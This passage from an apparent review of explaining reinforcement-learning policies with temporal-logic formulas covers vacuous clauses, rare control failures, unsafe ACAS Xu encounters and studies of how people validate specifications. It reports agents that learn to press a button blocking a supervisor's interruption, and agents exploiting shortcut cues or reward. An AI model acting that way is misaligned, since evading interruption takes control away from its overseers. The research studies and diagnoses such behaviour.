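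| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy that earns the most task reward is not the one that best satisfies the formula | Safe Interruptibility |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards reliably produce policies that satisfy the formula, and others don't | A grid with bombs, where the progress reward worked in 28 of 28 training runs and the others in none |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Most clauses in 173 published specifications |

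On Frozen Lake, Bacchiani compared each policy's score for "reset" with the average score of policies that had nearly the same success rate and task reward. On average, policies trained on the final reward scored 0.237 higher than the comparison policies (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325 higher), and those trained on the progress reward scored 0.165 lower (0.060 to 0.270 lower). Policies trained on the task reward alone scored 0.073 lower, but the interval includes zero.

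Rewarding the robot for satisfying the formula at the end of a run therefore made it less likely to use the reset clause. This may be because a robot that avoids "act" can't fail to reset, which makes avoidance easier to learn. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, another learning algorithm and other settings to check that the result did not depend on the original set-up.

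The policies trained on the task reward alone also show why a low score is easy to over-interpret. Their reward did not depend on "act" or "reset", but they used the clause about as often as comparable policies did, presumably because the route they happened to learn crossed both squares. A score of 0 shows that the robot went to "reset" after "act", but not that it went there because of "act".

In Taxi, the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and a maintenance warning requires it to visit a certain location. All fifteen policies, five for each of three rewards, avoided the warning, so each scores 1 for the visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment rather than the training. That is plausible, but agreement among fifteen policies is weaker evidence than a calculated minimum score of 1. There may be a successful route through the warning that none of the rewards encouraged.

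In Safe Interruptibility, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent can press a button that prevents this. The formula is "F goal and G not button". With the task reward alone, the agent learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs, and these policies never satisfied the formula. With either of the other rewards, the agent learned not to press the button in all 50 runs and satisfied the formula half the time, the highest probability the environment allows.

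An extraction program would be useful here only if someone had included "button" among the propositions. From the 47 policies, it could then return "F button", which is true, not vacuous, and exactly what a supervisor needs to know.

### Weakening a clause and training again

To find out whether a clause influenced training, one could weaken or delete it, train again and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this experiment can fail to isolate the clause's influence. The argument has four steps:

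1. Take a strong formula and a weak one, such that every run that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one.
2. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its run satisfies the training formula and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the formula, which can't exceed 1.
3. Suppose some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. It then also satisfies the weak one with probability 1.
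4. The policy therefore earns the highest possible reward under both formulas, and training on either may produce it.

On the lake with two routes, the strong formula includes the reset clause and the weak one omits it, but both routes are optimal under both formulas. If a robot trained with the clause avoids "act" and one trained without it goes through "act", the difference may only reflect which of several equally good policies each robot learned. Finding no difference would also be inconclusive, because both robots could have learned the same optimal policy.

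The theorem also applies to Bacchiani's progress reward, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ measures how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over a run, these rewards sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. The expected total is c + k × P(satisfied), where c and k are constants and k is positive, so the same policies are optimal as with the final reward. The different results from these two rewards on Frozen Lake therefore came from how the learner chose among equally good policies.

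The theorem applies only if some policy is certain to satisfy the strong formula. In the earlier slippery-ice examples, no policy is certain to reach the goal, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover every way of rewarding progress.

Many experiments of this kind fail for simpler reasons. The weakened formula may always be true, or it may allow the same runs as the original in that environment, as when we delete "G not hole" on the lake. Two weakenings may also produce the same formula. Replacing "reset" with "true" and replacing "act" with "false" both make the reset clause true of every run, so retraining couldn't show which of the two words mattered.

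Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for such problems: 149 formulas from DeepLTL and 24 tasks from Reward Machines, two methods for training agents on temporal tasks. They contain 4,526 clause occurrences, meaning places where one could replace part of a formula:

| Result of the screen | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Weakening gives the same formula as another weakening | 3,482 |
| The whole formula depends on the part | 1,297 |
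| Passed the screen | 631 (14%) |

An occurrence can have both problems, so the numbers add up to more than 4,526. The result means that weakening the other 86% of the occurrences and retraining would be a poor way to find out whether they influence training. It doesn't mean that they have no influence, because Bacchiani didn't train any policies on these specifications.

A better experiment uses two objectives that no single run can satisfy. Bacchiani trained 50 policies to cross the lake with a visit to "act" and 50 to cross it without one. Both objectives are fully achievable and allow the same task reward. Every policy achieved its own objective, and the two groups spent their time in different squares. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, was 0.618, while chance differences between training runs would rarely exceed 0.026.

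This shows that the measurement can detect an influence when there is one. That result was expected, because one group earned its reward for visiting a square and the other for avoiding it. The experiment does not show how much the reset clause influenced any of the earlier policies.

### What applies to extracted properties

Bacchiani studied formulas that guided training or were written to test the result, and did not extract any from trained policies. The environments are also small enough to store each policy in a table and calculate every probability exactly. Only one of them showed matched excess. For a large neural policy, we can still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs. The environmental floor is harder to estimate because it involves every possible policy, and failing to find one that uses the clause doesn't prove that none exists.

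The vacuity test applies unchanged to extracted properties, because it needs only a formula and some runs. Vacuity is arguably a bigger problem for extracted properties than for requirements. A robot that never steps on "act" satisfies the requirement "after 'act', visit 'reset'". But someone who reads the same rule as a description of the robot will expect it to visit "reset" if placed on "act", which it may never have learned to do.

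The test also suggests a better description. If "reset" never matters, the runs satisfy "G not act", which is shorter, stricter and doesn't imply a habit the robot lacks. If the only evidence is recorded runs, though, the stricter formula is more likely to fail on the next run.

Programs that return the shortest formula often avoid vacuous formulas automatically. Suppose "reset" occurs once in a formula that fits all the accepted and rejected runs, and replacing it with "false" leaves the formula true of every accepted run. The new formula is stricter, so it is still false of every rejected run. It is also shorter after simplification, as when "G (act implies F reset)" becomes "G not act". A program like Neider and Gavran's would therefore never return the original. Rejected runs from the same environment also rule out formulas that the environment forces to be true, since those formulas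 would be true of the rejected runs too. Methods that learn only from accepted runs lack this protection.

Vacuous parts are more likely when a method has to use every proposition, like the search by Yuasa and colleagues. They also tested it on a simulated robot that had learned to drive to a goal from a reward that didn't come from a formula. The propositions were "goal", "hazard" and "vase", where "vase" means that the robot is practically touching a vase. The best explanation that the search found was

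F (goal or not vase) and G not hazard.

Any run that starts away from the vase satisfies the first clause immediately. If we replace "goal" with "false", the clause becomes "F not vase", which is still true of those runs. The clause that should describe the robot's task therefore doesn't require the robot to move. The robot reached the goal in about 60% of its runs, but the formula would fit equally well if it never did.

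Yuasa and colleagues consider the clause reasonable because the robot sometimes missed the goal and occasionally hit the vase. The runner-up, "F not goal and G (not hazard or not vase)", contains even less information, yet its divergence from the robot's policy was only about 0.01% higher. Three of the same researchers address the problem in a later paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026). They describe the explanations from existing methods as typically verbose, inconsistent and loose, and add a simplification process that filters the propositions.

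Bacchiani's theorem also points to a problem with the earlier search. If the policy to be explained is optimal for two candidate formulas, comparing it with a policy trained on each may not show which formula is right. Yuasa and colleagues address this by choosing among several trained policies for each candidate, but for the driving robot they trained only one per candidate. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to their rewards, which depend on the size of the robustness margins, but two formulas can share an optimal policy under such rewards too.

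The findings about training rewards don't apply to extracted properties. An extracted property played no part in training, so it makes no sense to ask whether one of its clauses influenced the policy or whether a different reward would have made the formula easier to learn. One can still ask why the policy behaves as the property describes. For "F button", one could retrain the agent with a penalty for pressing the button and check whether the formula still holds.

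## Behaviour that extracted properties leave out

A list of properties can be true of every recorded run, with no vacuous parts, and still omit the most important behaviour. That behaviour may occur only from rare starting states or after conditions change. It may result from a series of decisions that each look reasonable, or it may be something nobody thought to ask about.

### Bad runs from rare states

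Extraction programs usually learn from sampled runs, and a sample will probably miss anything that happens from only a few starting states. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for such states in two standard control problems. They proved that some controllers with good average scores have runs that go badly for thousands of steps or forever.

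In one of the problems, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Each step costs θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001a², where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and a is the motor's action. The best possible score is 0. The researchers trained a deep network and fitted a ten-neuron network and several short formulas to its decisions. They also tested a formula that other researchers had published:

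a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω) / cos θ + 0.27

| Controller | Average score, training simulator | Average score, altered simulator | Worst run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Two formulas of their own | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 (for one of them) |

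The altered simulator updates the pendulum's position using its old velocity instead of its new one. The averages come from runs of 200 steps and the worst runs last 1,000 steps, but a pendulum adds almost nothing to its total penalty while it stays upright.

The published formula matches the deep network's average score in the training simulator and is far easier to read. In 100 simulated runs from rest, it always brought the pendulum upright. An extraction program could infer "F G upright" from those runs, which for a finite run means that the pendulum is upright at the end. With time steps half as long, however, some runs settle into endless swinging. Shorter steps follow the physics more closely, so a real pendulum might do the same.

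The worst run in the table has an average penalty of 9.87 per step, which is π², the penalty for hanging straight down without moving. Both of the researchers' own formulas apply no force in exactly that position, so a pendulum that starts there at rest stays there. A random sample of starting states would almost never include that exact state.

To prove that a bad run exists, Cyranka and colleagues first use an evolutionary search to find the starting state whose run receives the largest total penalty. If the run seems to repeat itself, they write the cycle as a list of states. Each state must be exactly what the simulator produces from the one before, and the first must follow from the last. These conditions form a set of equations, which a computer solves approximately. The computer then repeats the calculation with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to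 contain it. This shows that an exact solution lies very close to the approximate one, so the cycle can't be an effect of rounding errors. For one of their own formulas, they proved that such a cycle exists even in the simulator used for training, which means that a pendulum on that cycle never settles upright.

They found no stable cycles of this kind for the deep network on the pendulum. In the other problem, swinging up a pole on a cart, the only cycles they proved to exist for the deep network were small wobbles around the upright position. They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Two problems and a few controllers are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result should worry anyone who plans to replace a network with a short formula for the sake of readability.

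Adding a probability to the property makes it true, but the property still leaves out the same behaviour. "The pendulum ends upright in at least 99% of runs" can be correct without showing that some runs fail. Averages also hide rare failures. When Sakano and colleagues retrained their policies using feedback from six STL rules, total robustness improved for all six, but the worst violation became less severe for only three.

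### Following the wrong cue in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with only a slight delay, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

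Consider two agents, one that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent, and the formula "G (ball above paddle implies up)", where "up" means that the agent moves its paddle up. With some invented heights, the agents would move as follows:

| Game | Ball | Opponent | Agent's paddle | Ball-follower | Opponent-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 58 | 40 | up | up |
| Standard | 20 | 23 | 40 | down | down |
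| Opponent stands still | 60 | 23 | 40 | up | down |

In the two standard positions, the formula about the ball and "G (opponent above paddle implies up)" are both true of both agents, so an extraction program has no basis for choosing between them. The formula about the ball becomes false of the opponent-follower only in the last row.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with agents that must base their decisions on named features, such as the distance between two objects. They used VIPER to convert each agent's final decision step into a tree. The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the scores of both these agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of the screen areas that mattered to the deep networks had highlighted the ball and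 both paddles, which looked sensible.

The tree suggested that the agent depended on the opponent's position, and hiding the opponent confirmed it. New agents trained without the opponent in their inputs could play both versions of the game. Removing the input is more reliable than checking a formula about the ball, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position can't depend on it.

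Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied the same idea to many Atari games. They changed values in the games' memory to create variants, most of them meant to be easier. In their Pong variant, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. These are the scores of agents trained with six different algorithms, on a scale from −21 to 21:

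| Algorithm | Standard Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

About 130 people also played, each on one of 15 games and then on a variant of it. Their scores rose on 13 of the games and fell on two. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Agents that used decision trees over named objects were the most robust overall, losing less than 30% of their score on nine games. Simpler controllers were more robust here, whereas Cyranka and colleagues found the opposite. The trees receive object positions instead of pixels, so a change of colour can't affect them, which explains part of their advantage.

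A lower score isn't always evidence of a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Delfosse and colleagues noted that agents tend to learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead, which earns more points than the rescue. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, they removed the agents' main source of points, and the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The Pong result is stronger evidence of a shortcut because the variant leaves the ball unchanged and alters only the misleading cue.

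### Collision avoidance, one decision at a time

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice (five options) and the number of seconds until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine options). The network receives the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

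Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Below, "clear" means "clear of conflict", distances are in feet, and speeds are in feet per second. Individual networks are identified by the previous advice and the number of seconds until vertical separation is lost.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 away, speed at most 60; own speed at least 1,145 | score for "clear" at most 1,500 | all 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
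| 2 | Same as 1 | "clear" does not have the worst score | the 36 used after a turn | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | 1,500–1,800 away, straight ahead and approaching; own speed at least 980, intruder's at least 960 | not "clear" | 42 (all but "clear" with 60, 80 or 100 s) | proved for all 42 |
| 4 | 1,500–1,800 away, straight ahead, same heading; own speed at least 1,000, intruder's 700–800 | not "clear" | the same 42 | proved for all 42 |
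| 5 | 250–400 away, ahead to the left, opposite heading; both speeds at most 400 | strong right | "clear", 0 s | proved |
| 6 | 12,000–62,000 away, at least 40° off the nose, opposite heading | "clear" | "clear", 0 s | proved |
| 7 | Any | no strong turn | "clear", 100 s | no answer |
| 8 | Behind to the right, similar heading; both speeds at least 600 | "clear" or weak left | weak left, 100 s | false |
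| 9 | 2,000–7,000 away, ahead to the right, opposite heading; both speeds at most 150 | strong left | weak right, 5 s | proved |
| 10 | At least 36,000 away, at least 40° to the left, opposite heading; own speed at least 900, intruder's at least 600 | "clear" | strong left, 20 s | proved |

The researchers judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Property 8 failed on an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

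These are proofs about real networks, which was a considerable achievement in 2017. But each property concerns a single decision, and some apply only to a tiny region of inputs. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' permitted input range. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied that question with all 45 networks in a closed loop. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the system follows all advice exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

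They worked backwards from all possible unsafe situations, one second at a time, looking for a path from a permitted start. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. They usually found an unsafe encounter in under a minute. When they replayed these encounters without the rounding, the original networks also failed.

In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft with the system flies at 114:

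| Second | Distance (ft) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,462 | clear |
| 8 | 54,540 | weak right |
| 55 | 7,604 | strong right |
| 59 | 3,418 | weak right |
| 61 | 1,299 | strong right |
| 62 | 254 | strong right |

Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned, but the system steered its aircraft into the intruder's path.

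None of the ten properties applies at any moment of this encounter, so the encounter satisfies all ten vacuously. The aircraft is too slow for properties 1 to 4. Properties 5 and 6 concern a network that the system uses at the start, but they apply only when the two aircraft have opposite headings. Properties 7 to 10 concern networks that the system never uses here. The other three unsafe encounters for which Bak and Tran publish full traces also satisfy all ten properties vacuously.

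More properties of the same kind would not have been enough. In another encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps advising turns to the same side. The aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, and they still come within 309 feet of each other. The property "if an intruder is in range, advise a turn" holds throughout this encounter. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range. Finding that fault requires combining the advice with the motion of both aircraft.

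Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the system is safe under restricted conditions, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. All of these results concern an early prototype, so they don't show that any aircraft now in service is unsafe.

### Questions nobody asked

In the cart-pole problem studied by Cyranka and colleagues, the reward depends only on the pole's angle. One of their control formulas brought the pole almost exactly upright and kept it there, while the cart moved away faster and faster. "F G upright" is true of that run, but a reader can't tell from it that the cart doesn't stop. A list of such properties also doesn't show that the cart's motion was left out.

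Engineers who verify hardware designs face the same problem and have developed coverage measures to deal with it. For one kind of measure, they alter one small part of a circuit, such as the value of a signal in one state, and check all the properties again. If every property is still true, the list doesn't constrain that part of the circuit. The vacuity test instead changes the formula and leaves the system as it is.

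The same measure is easy to apply by hand to the robot on dry ice. The example policy moves down from cells 0, 4 and 9 and right from cells 8, 13 and 14. Suppose it also moves right from cell 1, left from cell 3, and down from cells 2, 6 and 10. The policy then has one action for each of 11 cells, and replacing a single action with any of the other three gives 33 altered policies. The properties to check are "F goal" and "G not hole".

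At cell 8, for example, the robot normally moves right. If it moves left instead, it bumps into the edge forever. If it moves up, it reaches cell 4 and then moves straight back to 8. If it moves down, it falls into the hole at 12. "F goal" becomes false in all three cases, so the check detects each change. Moving right instead of down at cell 9 still leads to the goal, so both properties remain true and the check misses the change.

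| Changed cell | Altered policies | Detected with runs from cell 0 | Detected with runs from every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the usual route (0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14) | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Elsewhere (1, 2, 3, 6, 10) | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 33 | 16 (48%) | 29 (88%) |

When runs start only from cell 0, the robot never reaches five of the cells, so the properties don't describe its behaviour there. Five of the undetected changes would send it directly into a hole from one of those cells. Checking the properties from every starting cell detects all five. The four changes that remain undetected affect only the robot's route to the goal. An owner who doesn't mind which route it takes can ignore them, so coverage below 100% isn't necessarily a fault.

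A coverage check could have revealed the gap in the ACAS Xu properties before anyone knew about the collisions, because changing the advice at any second of the encounter in the table leaves all ten properties true.

High coverage can also be misleading. "F goal" alone detects the same 29 changes as both properties together, yet it leaves out the holes. A complete table of actions would detect all 33 changes without explaining the policy. In standard Pong, "G (ball above paddle implies up)" would score well, since many changes to the agent's moves would make it false. But it would score just as well for an agent that follows the opponent. Detecting this shortcut requires changing the game as well as the policy.

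It is also unclear which changes to try on a neural policy. The lake policy has 33 obvious ones, but a network has thousands or millions of weights, and changing one may affect the action in many states or in none. Changing the action in one region of states at a time seems more useful, but someone has to choose the regions, and each change requires a new round of checking.

### Searching, comparing and monitoring

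A good search for counterexamples finds rare failures far better than random testing does. Bak and Tran also simulated 300 million random encounters, half at equal altitude and half with changing altitude. About 1,700 of the equal-altitude encounters were unsafe, compared with about seven of those with changing altitude. In the unsafe equal-altitude encounters, the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

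Both kinds of search require someone to define what counts as bad. In the cart-pole problem, a search for low rewards would have missed the runaway cart, because a balanced pole earns nearly the maximum reward. Cyranka and colleagues found such runs by adding the speeds of the cart and pole to the cost function and switching off the rule that ends a run when the cart goes too far. Unlike most searches, Bak and Tran's proves safety when it finds no violation, but only for the rounded system and an intruder that never turns.

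Comparing policies, as in the campsite example, can raise questions nobody had thought of, but it does not expose habits the policies share. In standard Pong, the DQN and PPO agents score 19 and 18, but both drop to −15 when the opponent stands still. Comparing their behaviour in the standard game would probably not reveal the shortcut, since both agents seem to rely on it. Similarly, comparing the ACAS Xu networks with the table they replaced can reveal errors in the compression, as property 8 did, but not errors already in the table.

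A monitor checks the properties while the policy is in use, so it covers the conditions that arise, including ones that nobody simulated. But it can only report violations of those properties. With the ten ACAS Xu properties, it would have raised no alarm in the 62 seconds before the near-collision. A monitor checking that the aircraft were at least 500 feet apart would have raised one at second 62, too late to help. To warn earlier, a monitor has to predict what will happen, as the safeguard by Zhu and colleagues did for the pendulum, and the accuracy of its warnings then depends on the accuracy of its model of the environment.

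A monitor could also raise an alarm when the current situation is unlike those in which the properties were checked. In the Pong variant, the ball and the opponent are often at very different heights, which almost never happens in the standard game. A monitor that tracked this difference in height would detect the change at once, but one that tracked only the ball and the agent's paddle might miss it until the agent began to lose.

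## Whether people can judge a policy from formulas

A property can be true, tight and free of vacuous parts but still be of little use if readers misunderstand it. The final claim in the argument for offering formulas as explanations was that readers can use them to predict or judge a policy. Several research groups have tested parts of that claim on people.

### Four tasks

People can do four different things with a formula, and someone who is good at one may be bad at another. For the robot on the lake and the formula "G not hole", they are:

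| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | What does the formula mean? | The robot never enters a hole. |
| Checking a trace | Does run B satisfy it? | No, because run B ends in a hole. |
| Predicting the policy | On dry ice, which way will the robot move from cell 8? | Not down. It could still move left, up or right. |
| Validation | Is every run that the formula allows acceptable? | No, if the owner wants the robot to reach the goal. |

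Validation is the hardest, because it requires thinking about every trace the formula allows. Of the 195 possible traces on the lake, 96 satisfy "G not hole". The robot reaches the goal in 95 of these and wanders until time runs out in the other. Someone who imagines only a few typical runs will probably miss that one and wrongly conclude that the formula guarantees success.

People who validate a formula also learn about the formula rather than the policy. On dry ice, the example policy never runs out of time. An owner who notices the problem has learned only that "G not hole" isn't enough reason to accept the robot, and should then check whether "F goal" is also true.

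### Reading formulas and checking traces

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic (LTL). Two of them had been to a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's brief introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They began by having 90 students on a logic course write and answer questions about formulas, to find out which ones cause trouble. They then put the most revealing questions to three more groups, all with some training in LTL:

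| Group | People | Errors translating formulas into English | Errors translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students who explained their reasoning aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Most of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights. The formula "red U green" ("red until green") requires the green light to come on at some point, but about half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, read it as allowing the green light to never come on. Others wrongly thought the red light had to go off when the green one came on.

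Another common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't contain one. "Red implies X X X red" means only that if the red light is on at the start of the trace, it is on three steps later. Some people, including researchers, read it as applying whenever the red light is on.

A few people also took "G (red implies (X not red and X X red))" to mean that the red light blinks forever, overlooking that the formula is vacuously true if the light never comes on.

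When the 57 students judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, 64 of their 513 answers (12%) showed this kind of misreading.

Mistakes like these would affect how people understand extracted properties. One of the formulas Roy and colleagues learned for the campsite policies was "not hole U a", which requires the robot to reach campsite a and avoid the holes on the way. A reader who makes the usual mistake about "until" would think the robot might never reach the campsite.

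There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. A program writes the extracted property, so people only have to read it, and reading was much easier than writing. Greenman and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that had caused trouble before, so error rates for ordinary formulas are probably lower.

### Judging everything a formula allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested validation directly in *STL*. They first reviewed the evidence other researchers had offered for calling formulas interpretable. They searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable" and found 25 that made this claim about specifications. Three cited relevant work in the social sciences, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues cite as examples Camacho and McIlraith, Li and colleagues, and DeCastro and colleagues,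 whose arguments for readable formulas were described earlier.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public but including some researchers in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), and had to choose one of three answers:

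- The specification is valid, meaning that blue wins in every run that satisfies it.
- It is invalid because no run can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

Everyone received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorers also got a bonus.

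On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

Each specification appeared in one of three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, or a decision tree. Participants said they preferred the English version, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem. Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy either, although participants showed a slight tendency to make more mistakes on complicated specifications.

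The validity of the specification did make a large difference. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but the reverse was true on specifications that allowed blue to lose (effects of 0.82 and −1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning run and stopped when they found it. They saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed the trace questions from Greenman and colleagues, where people had more trouble with traces that violate a formula than with traces that satisfy it. Mistaking an invalid specification for a valid one is the more dangerous error for anyone approving a policy, because it means overlooking ways the policy could fail.

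People who were more familiar with formal methods did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 participants who rated their familiarity at four or five out of five were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A group of 13 is too small to reveal a slight difference, but such a difference would hardly help a manager decide which of an expert's judgements to trust.

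### Having people build example runs

If people fail because they don't think about enough runs, it might help to make them construct some. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 adults in *STL*, a follow-up to the earlier paper with one researcher in common. In their simpler game, a single blue player has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player, and the red players again stay still. The specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49 before. Each participant judged ten of them, choosing only between "valid" and "invalid".

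One group only read the specifications. The other two had to support each answer with example runs that satisfied the specification, giving three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any run that violated the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No example runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
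| Example runs, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. The groups were small, especially after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up. A rough calculation from their figures puts the effect of checked example runs between 6 points worse and 16 points better, so the exercise may have helped somewhat, but it doubled the time people spent.

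When no program checked the participants' example runs, 34% of the runs violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some participants had ignored part of the specification, and others had miscounted a time limit by one step. But understanding a specification was not enough to judge whether it was valid. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have supplied runs that satisfied it.

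This makes sense because an invalid specification can allow many winning runs as well as losing ones. Someone asked for three runs that satisfy "G not hole" and reach the goal could easily find them without noticing that a run in which time runs out also satisfies the formula. A better strategy, used by one participant, was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and check whether the specification would stop it.

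As in the earlier experiment, participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. But this time their accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the strong bias towards answering "valid" may depend on the game or the choice of answers.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The 20-point gap between these two averages overstates any improvement in people's ability to validate, because blind guessing gives 33% with three answers and 50% with two. If each person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, a score of 45% with three answers means knowing the answer to about 18% of the questions, and a score of 65% with two means knowing 30%, which is a gap of 12 points.

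Even this comparison is unreliable. People in the earlier experiment favoured "valid" when they guessed. The games, the instructions and the lengths of the specifications also differed between the experiments, and only Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up. Still, people in both experiments were wrong far too often for anyone to rely on their judgement of whether a robot is safe.

### Are these tests fair to formulas?

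Participants in both experiments had little training and almost no help. A proponent of explaining policies with formulas could reasonably object that nobody would use formulas under those conditions.

The reply is partly right about training, because familiarity improved scores in the larger experiment and only seven participants in the follow-up rated their familiarity above three out of five. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on Z, another specification language. Vinter and colleagues found that years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. When a specification referred to real things, even trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning about them. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a verification class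 were right about symbols 89% of the time, implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

So training helps, but a short course probably isn't enough. Siu and colleagues add that experts in formal methods mostly practise writing rules, and that practice in finding ways to break them, which auditors have, may be more useful. Nobody in these experiments had that kind of training for the task.

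The reply is also partly right about help. In both games, "blue wins" is an exact condition, so a program could have worked out every answer. An engineer who can write down what a policy must do should have a program check the policy against that requirement instead of validating a list of extracted properties by eye. People have to validate a specification only when nobody has managed to write down everything they want. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to write down, such as watching out for cyclists, and argue that people who can't validate a simple aim will do worse with a complicated one. This is plausible, but people know far more about traffic than about an unfamiliar grid game, which might help them think of dangerous cases.

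The shortest specification in either experiment had 17 symbols. Properties such as "F goal and G not hole" are much shorter, so they may be easier to validate. But Greenman and colleagues used formulas about that short, and their trained readers still misread many of them.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim, common in the literature, that a specification is interpretable simply because it is a formula or can be translated into English. They don't show that formulas are useless for judging policies.

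### Predicting actions from a decision tree

None of the experiments so far asked people to predict a policy's next action. The closest evidence concerns decision trees. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extracts small trees from networks that play Atari games. The method compresses the screen into 16 numerical features. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, it looks for a state on the border between each of the 36 pairs of actions, then fits a tree to the actions the network takes in those states.

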